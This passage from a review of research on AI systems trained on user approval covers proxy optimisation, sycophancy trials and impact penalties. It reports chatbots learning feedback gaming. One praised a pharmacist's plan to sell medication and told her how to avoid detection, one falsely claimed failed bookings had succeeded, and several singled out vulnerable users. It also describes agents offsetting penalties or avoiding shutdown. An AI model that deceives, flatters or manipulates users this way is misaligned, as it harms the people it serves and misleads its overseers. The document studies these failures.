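This is how much the person gains from a little more of attribute $i$, relative to the resources it uses up. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, then each further gain in the proxy is worth less to the person while using resources taken from things they now value more. (They also require that utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that no attribute ever becomes nearly free.)

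Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that revenue starts at 2, engagement quality at 4, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, and that none can fall below zero. True utility starts at 18. The system's proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Raising the proxy may at first raise true utility too, and if the system passes through the point where all four attributes are 5, true utility reaches 20, the highest possible. The proxy is 10 at that point and can still rise. It peaks at about 14.1, when diversity and well-being are at zero. True utility is then also about 14.1, lower than at the start, although the designers would have seen their metric improve throughout.

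Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that three remedies work if utility and cost are further assumed to be smooth and suitably curved. One is to forbid the system from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. The proxy can then match true utility exactly, so raising the proxy also raises true utility. In the example, diversity and well-being stay at 6, and true utility ends at about 19.5.

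Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly. This doesn't help if the system might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, in which case the safest course is to switch it off at once. But if the system never wastes resources, the designer can give it the attributes to which the person is currently most sensitive, let it run briefly, and then choose again. True utility is certain to rise as long as the system moves slowly compared with the updates. Combining the two remedies works best. If the system trades off only the attributes to which the person is most and least sensitive at each step, and leaves the rest alone, it converges on the best possible state, which in the example is 20.

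The theorem is narrower than people sometimes suggest. It describes optimisation carried to its limit, but optimisation of a real feed may stop while improving the proxy still benefits users. It also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the named ones, and some don't. For example, a chatbot may become more pleasant and more accurate in the same update. Finally, it assumes that the person's values stay fixed, so it covers harm from neglecting what they value but not harm from changing what they want.

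This last limit also affects the remedies. Updating the proxy requires a designer who knows what the person cares about most at each moment. If the system has been influencing the person, what they tell the designer may reflect that influence. Holding the omitted attributes fixed avoids this problem, but it requires stopping the system from affecting many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard to do reliably.

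### Training a chatbot on simulated users

The theorem concerns what an ideal optimiser would do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what ordinary training does to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its makers had already trained to be safe.

The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft. In the second, users asked an assistant to book something with a tool that always failed, but couldn't see that it had failed. In the third, users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. These covered 28 scenarios and about 128,000 opening prompts. Another language model played the users and rated the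 replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist chatbot encouraged people to act on their temptations. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy, it praised the plan and told her how to avoid detection. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot that advised on risky activities learned to leave out their drawbacks.

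Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for this, so the researchers divided the simulated users into those who would and those who wouldn't. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from their profiles and to behave badly mainly with them. In a harder version, both groups began with identical messages, and the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and, by mistake, in 20% of conversations with the others.

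Two precautions helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training often worked better, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found no change in the harmful models, and they found no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

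Williams and colleagues call this behaviour feedback gaming, as distinct from tampering, in which a system alters a person's values to get better ratings. The simulated users didn't need to change, because their ratings were already a poor guide to what was good for them. The experiment included no real people, and some of its conditions were artificial, such as a booking tool that never works. Its strongest claim is that training can find even a small minority of real users who reward harmful replies. It doesn't establish how often this happens in products. The model is also old and weak by 2026 standards, so current models might resist such training better or exploit it more skilfully.

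Later work with real users has found milder effects. Meta's heart-trained chatbot became gushing, which is much less harmful than recommending theft, though its safety score also fell. Nie and colleagues found a different failure in the twelfth version of their character model. They had trained a separate model to predict which replies people would find engaging, and it scored the twelfth version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second such model, trained on different data, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. With real users, the new version reduced depth of engagement by 2.9%. Training had exploited errors in the predictions, so it failed to raise even engagement, which is itself only a proxy. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning sign, which helps catch bad predictions of engagement but can't detect when engagement is bad for users.

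User feedback may not be the only source of the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that some researchers have found flattery in models before any feedback training, although the result didn't hold for OpenAI's models. It also cites an earlier comparison in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. The datasets developers use to teach models human preferences rewarded this kind of behaviour. So replacing users with paid raters would remove the chance to target individuals, as Williams and colleagues point out, but the raters would still reward some flattery.

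### A chatbot trained for long-term well-being

If every short-term signal rewards pleasing people, designers could aim for long-term well-being instead. Anderson and colleagues propose that each major provider offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for that goal. The default assistant would remain for writing code or summarising documents, where immediate approval is a reasonable guide.

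Their case rests on examples like a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fair answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation, and no rating of a single reply would penalise that. A good mentor would eventually say something unwelcome. In the proposed mode, users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would explain any pushback in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

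The first difficulty is getting a signal to train on. Someone who sends a chatbot twenty messages a day receives about 600 replies in a month. If the company asks whether they regret anything, most people won't answer, and each answer it does get has to serve as the score for all 600 replies, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to handle it. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. Training a model to predict the outcome from a partial conversation takes more. Comparing whole conversations by their eventual outcomes, such as how much the user regrets, takes the most.

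The predictive model can supply frequent rewards without changing what the system ultimately aims at, using a technique called potential-based shaping. If $\Phi(s_t)$ is the predicted outcome at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the system receives an extra reward of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

A reply earns extra reward when it improves the forecast. Over a whole conversation the intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the policy that was best before is still best. This makes learning faster, but as Anderson and colleagues say, it doesn't help specify the objective. If the final score is regret, the system learns to minimise it, which it can do by lowering people's standards or leaving them with a flattering account of what happened. Scoring individual replies brings back the original problem in another form, since a chatbot can learn to sound as though it is broadening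 someone's perspective.

A longer horizon can also make things worse, because by Carroll and colleagues' theorem it can make changing the user worthwhile for the system. Anderson and colleagues want a longer horizon so that the system can count the later harm from a pleasing reply. Whether this helps depends on whether the final measurement would still register the harm after the user had changed.

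Anderson and colleagues respond to several objections. They answer the worry that follow-up questions amount to surveillance by saying that the data should be minimal and voluntary, and that companies already train on engagement without such scrutiny. Some critics would rather add reminders and warnings to the product and leave training alone, but Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep working against such features. They answer the charge of paternalism by pointing to the user's freedom to choose and reverse the mode, though they admit that defaults and labels still steer people. That seems a good answer for people who know they want a coach, but a weaker one for someone sliding into dependence, who may never turn the mode on or may turn it off at the first unwelcome remark. Overriding that person's choice would help only if the system were right about what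 is good for them.

### What is the target supposed to be?

Philosophers commonly sort accounts of well-being into three families, a division Derek Parfit made familiar in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what they want, often on the condition that they would still want it if well informed. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

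Anderson and colleagues say their proposal doesn't depend on any single doctrine, although they draw on Aristotle and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who tie well-being to flourishing and realising human potential. Their claim is plausible for many cases, since all three theories condemn a chatbot that encourages a gambler to steal. The claim is harder to defend once a developer has to assign numbers. In the thirty-day example, for instance, a hedonist should choose the captivating month, but the other two theories may well reject it.

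Each theory also leaves a designer with a different problem. For a hedonist, a target of pleasure omits nothing that matters, so the theorem about omitted attributes does not apply, and the remaining task is to measure pleasure accurately. A system that aims to satisfy desires can succeed by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy, unless the designer specifies which desires count. An objective list is harder to game this way, because friendship stays on the list even if the user stops caring about it. But someone has to write the list and weight its entries, and anything they forget is an omitted attribute.

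The best-known argument against the hedonist's target is a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would choose your experiences in advance, then float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected that most people would refuse to plug in. If experiences were all that mattered, they would have no reason to refuse. He suggested that people also want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with something beyond a man-made reality.

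A popular reply is that people refuse because of status quo bias, a tendency to prefer their current situation because it is current. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this idea in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could either stay or return to their real life. They split roughly in half when he told them nothing about that life, and again when he said that in reality they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. When he said that they were a prisoner in a maximum-security jail, nearly nine in ten chose to stay in the machine.

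In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers found that about five in six participants rejected the machine in a version close to Nozick's. He asked other participants what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither option was the status quo. Just over half recommended the machine.

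These studies undermine the claim that almost everyone cares about reality enough to refuse the machine, but they don't vindicate hedonism. If people cared only about how their lives felt, far more than half should have chosen the machine once the bias was gone, unless they doubted it would work as described. A hedonist can reply that people want plenty of things that do them no good, so a preference for reality doesn't show that reality is good for anyone. But someone who accepts that reply can't use the machine's popularity as evidence for hedonism either.

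For a company choosing one target for millions of users, the even split matters more than which theory is right. If it trains its system to maximise enjoyment, it accepts the machine on behalf of everyone, including the half who would refuse. It could ask each user which they prefer, but De Brigard's results suggest that the answer would depend on whether they were already used to the system.

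## What has been observed in people?

Most of what researchers know about AI systems that please people comes from studies of chatbots. The most informative are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which chatbot. The groups start out alike, so a difference between them at the end probably comes from the chatbot. Surveys of existing users can't separate a chatbot's effects from whatever led people to use it. However, most of the trials compare one chatbot with another, so they can show which design has worse effects, but seldom whether people would be better off with no chatbot.

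### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether liking and wanting diverge. The researchers ran two trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults, using Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that made the model act as if it sought a relationship with the user, and they added or subtracted it to make five versions. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and appeared invested in the user, while the coldest were formal and impersonal.

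In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed their own lives or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

After each conversation, people rated how engaging the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. The warm versions lost about 3 points over the month and the cold ones gained slightly more, so about half of the change came from people growing to like the cold versions. People did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage. A developer who relied on ratings of first conversations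 would overestimate the warm versions' advantage at the end of the month almost threefold.

Wanting, by contrast, rose. Each week people rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, which the paper calls separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones, and it rose faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so part of it may be ordinary sadness at an ending. But people also felt less understood by the model as the weeks went on, especially with the warm versions, whereas one would expect them to feel more understood in a deepening friendship.

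Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that liking fell while separation distress rose in 23% of participants. They treat this pattern as a sign that dependency is forming. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When people who discussed their own lives with a warm version were compared with those who debated policy with a cold one, it was one more for every 11. It is easy to read too much into these figures, because the classification uses only the direction of each change, however small, and separation distress rose on average in every group. Someone in the 23% might have liked the model slightly less each week and felt a little sad on the last day.

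Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so anyone who accepted gave up their own time. Forty-four percent accepted, and they had reported much more separation distress than the others. The rate was highest for the moderately warm versions but also high for the coldest, so warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly on average. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Participants weren't randomly assigned to trials, so the extra conversations may not be the cause.

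People who had used the warm versions for a month also rated themselves about 6 points out of 100 more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later. Over the month, people with warm versions also came to see the model as more like a friend, and moved about 5 points towards thinking that AI systems really are conscious, though most still thought they weren't.

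None of this made people measurably healthier or less lonely. The warm versions lifted mood slightly after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. At the end, emotional health was the same with warm and cold versions, and the estimate ruled out a difference of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation either way. Social health didn't differ significantly either. People who talked about their own lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had a single session, however, the policy debaters had improved and those who talked about their own lives were no worse off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken time from something better, though this comparison also lacks random assignment.

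Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found a clear trend towards relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little below the setting with the strongest effects. This is more concerning in practice than the results for extreme versions, which companies have little reason to sell.

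### Flattery and the people around the user

Warmth and flattery increased together in this experiment. On Kirk and colleagues' sycophancy test, the model scored 37% at the coldest setting they tried and 89% at the warmest. Other researchers have varied flattery on its own.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments mentioned earlier, in which flattery made people less willing to apologise. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that sided with either the narrator or the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

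The much-quoted 28% fall in willingness to repair the relationship comes from the invented conflicts. When people discussed their own conflicts, the fall was 10%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right. Both effects remained after the researchers controlled for personality, background and attitudes to AI. The Decoder reports that neither giving the replies a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that they came from an AI made a difference.

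In the experiment with invented conflicts, the other reply told people that the narrator was at fault, so part of the difference between the groups may come from criticism rather than flattery. In the live experiment, the researchers chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The word "dependence" in the title is stronger than the evidence. After one exchange, people trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers 9% higher and said they were more likely to come back. That gives a company a reason to build such a model, but it doesn't show that anyone would struggle to stop using it.

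*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed the first problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The study also ran for longer. In the main experiment, 1,364 US adults either had no AI or discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks.

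By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before and felt no less understood by them. Both groups felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, against 0.56 in the neutral group. People in the sycophantic group were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

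This is the closest finding in the research to the invented woman whose days without AI become worse because she has used the captivating assistant. In both cases, an appealing product makes the alternative look worse. But the two groups here differed by only about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, whereas her enjoyment of a day without AI falls from 5 to 2. The researchers had also labelled the satisfaction measure exploratory in advance, so the finding needs repeating. They tested one rival explanation, that the sycophantic chatbot had turned people against those they were in conflict with. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation didn't make them blame the other person more.

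Given a choice, people tend to prefer a sycophantic chatbot. In another of these experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

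The same preference appeared in a real product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. By the company's account, each change had looked good alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Standard tests before the launch found no problems, and users who tried the new version in a live comparison appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results. It released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The company's account describes how the model behaved, so it doesn't show how a few days of heavy flattery affected users.

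### Taking advice

A chatbot can also affect people through what it persuades them to do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. Among those who had discussed a problem, the rate was 78% when the model had access to personal details about the user and 74% when it did not.

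People reported following advice on serious matters as well as small ones. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The researchers also used an AI model to rate how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. People followed advice with high combined ratings about as often as advice with low ones.

The advice was mostly sound. A review found potentially harmful content in 0.09% of the model's messages, and a filter had blocked those messages. Yet following the advice had no measurable benefit. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse for a while, and after two to three weeks their well-being was no different from that of people who had chatted about their hobbies. One conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being, but the result fits Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which talking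 about one's own life brought no more benefit than talking about something else.

People may also overstate how far they follow advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants had a chance to win £97 and decided how much of it to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, they could talk it over with an AI or another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did with the money. Many people already have a view on how much to give away, so this doesn't show that they would ignore advice about a job or a medical symptom. But it is a reason to treat the 76% with some caution, since that figure is based entirely on what people said they had done.

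Many companies now let chatbots remember their users, which might make the chatbots more influential. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot either remembered previous sessions, had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or knew nothing about them. On most measures, personalisation made no difference. It didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot, accept more of its impossible suggestions or regret more of what they had told it. Kirk and colleagues had also found that memory had little effect.

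Some smaller results went the other way. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the chatbot that had a memory, although they didn't report being more open with it. They may also have accepted more of its plausible suggestions. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis, and with so many measures a few differences would appear by chance.

Repeated use seemed to matter more. Over the five days, all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent and useful. Afterwards, they found it more acceptable for people to seek friendship from a chatbot or share intimate information with one. They were also more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking people fell over the study in two groups but held steady in the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire answers, perhaps because people are less likely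 to mistake a chatbot for a friend when it draws on a file of facts. Every group used AI, so the shared changes could come partly from answering the same questions repeatedly or from spending a week thinking about advice.

### Does talking to a chatbot relieve loneliness?

The best evidence in favour of AI companions comes from short studies. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by Julian De Freitas in which lonely people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. An ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly. The companion helped about as much as talking to a person, and more than YouTube, video games or social media.

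Over longer periods the benefit is harder to find. A team at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-year students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. One likely reason is that another new student can become a friend, whereas a chatbot can only repeat the pleasant conversation. If so, the short-term and longer-term results can both be right, because a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening without giving the person a new friend.

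A chatbot designed for the purpose may do better. In autumn 2024, 486 students at three US institutions took part in a six-week trial of an AI app that offered short well-being exercises. Those with the app reported better moods, a stronger sense of belonging and less loneliness than those on a waiting list. Part of the difference may arise because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing.

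Studies of people who chose to use AI companions have found worse outcomes, but they are weaker evidence of cause. Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 244 of them shared their conversations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), heavy use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they came for companionship. People who disclosed more to the chatbot also had lower well-being, although disclosing more to other people is usually associated with higher well-being.

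The companions may have made these people lonelier, as the headline suggests, but unhappy people may also use companions more and have more distress to disclose. The researchers suspect a vicious circle in which loneliness leads to heavy use and heavy use to more loneliness, but a survey taken at one time can't distinguish that from lonely people seeking company. The association didn't hold for everyone. Some heavy users found the conversations meaningful or took pride in them, and they scored well on well-being.

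The survey shows a problem for companies that ask people why they use a product. Fewer than 12% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason, but about half described the chatbot with terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the shared conversations involved emotional or social support.

Randomised trials can also contain correlational results. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with nearly a thousand people, assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot most each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding has the same weakness as a survey. The same applies to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), in which people who saw the chatbot as more human reported greater effects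 on their relationships with family and friends. They also started with a stronger desire for social connection, which might explain both how they saw the chatbot and the effects they reported.

### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

The most serious reports concern individuals, and no trial has reproduced them. Besides the deaths already mentioned, some people reportedly became convinced of something false during long conversations with a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues describe one press report of a user who became absorbed in a speculative late-night chat for days and neglected sleep and food. When he asked the chatbot whether he was losing touch with reality, its reply drew him further into the story. In other cases, families describe people who grew more reliant on a chatbot and more withdrawn over weeks, and were then involuntarily hospitalised or jailed.

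Surviving transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote and when. In some reported conversations, it kept affirming an idea after the user had expressed doubt or distress, which is a failure whatever happened next. But we can't tell from transcripts what the person would have done without the chatbot. Someone entering a manic episode may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night because they are already ill, and the chatbot may also make the illness worse.

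Lawsuits go further and allege that companies are to blame. Kirk and colleagues cite a report about a suit claiming that OpenAI put engagement ahead of preventing suicide, and another about whether a chatbot company can be held responsible for the suicide of a teenager who had fallen in love with its product. These claims remain allegations unless a court finds them true or the company admits them. A settlement wouldn't establish them, since companies settle for many reasons.

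Reviews of such cases can be overinterpreted. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, reports on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that lists addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and suicidal acts among the possible outcomes of emotional relationships with chatbots. In the article's headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but the paper draws on existing research and, according to the article, finds that extensive use can be linked to such outcomes. The paper also cites benefits, including short-term relief from loneliness.

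The mild results of the trials also do not show that the severe cases are coincidences. Suppose that a chatbot drove one user in 10,000 into a crisis. A trial with 2,000 participants would probably include no such person, but there would be 80,000 among GPT-4o's users if the estimate of 800 million given by Luettgau and colleagues is right. The trials also avoided the conditions in the case reports. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single structured conversation for ethical and safety reasons, and Kirk and colleagues kept most sessions to ten minutes or less, whereas the people in the reports had often talked to a chatbot for hours a day. The trials therefore provide evidence about typical users in moderate use, while the case reports show what may happen to a few people in extreme use but not how often it happens.

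### Do the changes last?

None of these studies tests whether a change is irreversible. To test that, researchers would have to expose people repeatedly, stop, and then measure them again after a long gap, alongside an unexposed group. Each trial did only part of this.

| Study | Exposure | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply or one conversation | Straight afterwards |
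| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation | Two to three weeks later |
| Kirk and colleagues, smaller trial | One session | About a month later |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five daily conversations | After the last conversation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks, every other day | At the end of the three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | Four weeks, every weekday | After the last conversation |

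None of the studies that gave people many sessions measured them again after the sessions ended. The studies that did follow up later had given people only one session, which seems to have little lasting effect. In the smaller trial, people showed no effect of the model's warmth on their health, their interest in AI companions or their beliefs about whether AI is conscious a month after their session. Interest in AI companions and beliefs about AI consciousness had changed after four weeks of use, but nobody checked later whether they returned to normal.

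The woman in the thirty-day example is harmed through how she feels on days without the assistant, so a researcher would have to take the assistant away and follow her through those days. Companies sometimes create this situation by accident. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of users in distress after a companion service had an outage or changed its product. Researchers could learn from such events if they had measured the users beforehand and followed them for months afterwards, but the reports mostly describe the first reaction and so provide little evidence about recovery. Experiments can't fill this gap completely, because no ethics board should approve one expected to harm people permanently.

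A chatbot can also have lasting effects in a more ordinary way, by giving advice that people act on. People told Luettgau and colleagues that they had done so even when the action was consequential and hard to reverse. Someone who leaves a job or a partner after one conversation may be unable to go back, even if the conversation didn't change their tastes or values.

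## How do impact penalties work?

An impact penalty lowers a system's score in proportion to how much it has changed things. The designer of the box-moving robot then doesn't have to list vases, walls and sockets, because damage to any of them counts as a change. But many tasks require some change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however much someone wanted it, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty for breaking the eggs.

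At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the agent's action leads to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that number is weighted. Suppose that breaking a vase or some eggs incurs a single penalty of $0.5\beta$. If going round the vase loses one point, the agent will go round it whenever $\beta$ is above 2. If the omelette is worth 50 points, the agent will still make it unless $\beta$ is above 100.

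### What should the agent's effects be compared with?

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works well in a room where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Elsewhere, the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. This behaviour is called interference. Krakovna and colleagues showed it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who will eat it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and touching the dish doesn't get it there any faster. But once the customer has eaten, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

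The inaction baseline avoids the problem by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. But this baseline fails when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another simulation, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt so that it falls and breaks, which is called offsetting.

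*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. Under this baseline, the agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase, in the same step as it receives the reward. From then on, doing nothing would leave the vase intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

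Comparing outcomes one step at a time misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that step. Both groups of researchers therefore add inaction rollouts. They simulate what would happen if the agent took its action and then did nothing more, and compare that future with one in which it did nothing from the start of the step. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty applies when the agent puts it on the belt.

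Rollouts don't prevent every side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, because in the simulated future it does nothing more and the door stays open. Once the door is open, the baseline also includes a broken vase, since the vase will break if the agent does nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to close the door, though it would have a reason under the ordinary inaction baseline.

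For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends going back to the ordinary inaction baseline. To stop the agent from putting the rescued vase back, the designer would reward it for as long as the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks also have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem. Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo something the agent did, and a penalty can treat them differently only if it depends on the purpose of the task.

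Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe, but an agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that under the stepwise baseline, this agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too.

### How much has changed?

One deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. Without discounting, this is the agent's maximum probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$. With discounting, it also decreases with the number of steps needed. The unreachability measure is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another 99.

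Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this:

$$\text{deviation} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{x} \max\big(R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x),\, 0\big)$$

The formula averages how much less reachable each of the $M$ possible states $x$ of the world is than it would have been from the baseline, counting gains as zero. With two vases, there are four possible states, all reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, which gives a deviation of 1/2. Breaking both leaves one, which gives 3/4. The measure therefore grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Breaking ten vases gives 0.999, just under twice as much as breaking one.

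Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues proposed, uses goals in place of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, $R_1$ to $R_N$, which needn't have anything to do with the task. $Q_i(s, a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

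$$R(s,a) - \beta\, \frac{\sum_{i} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

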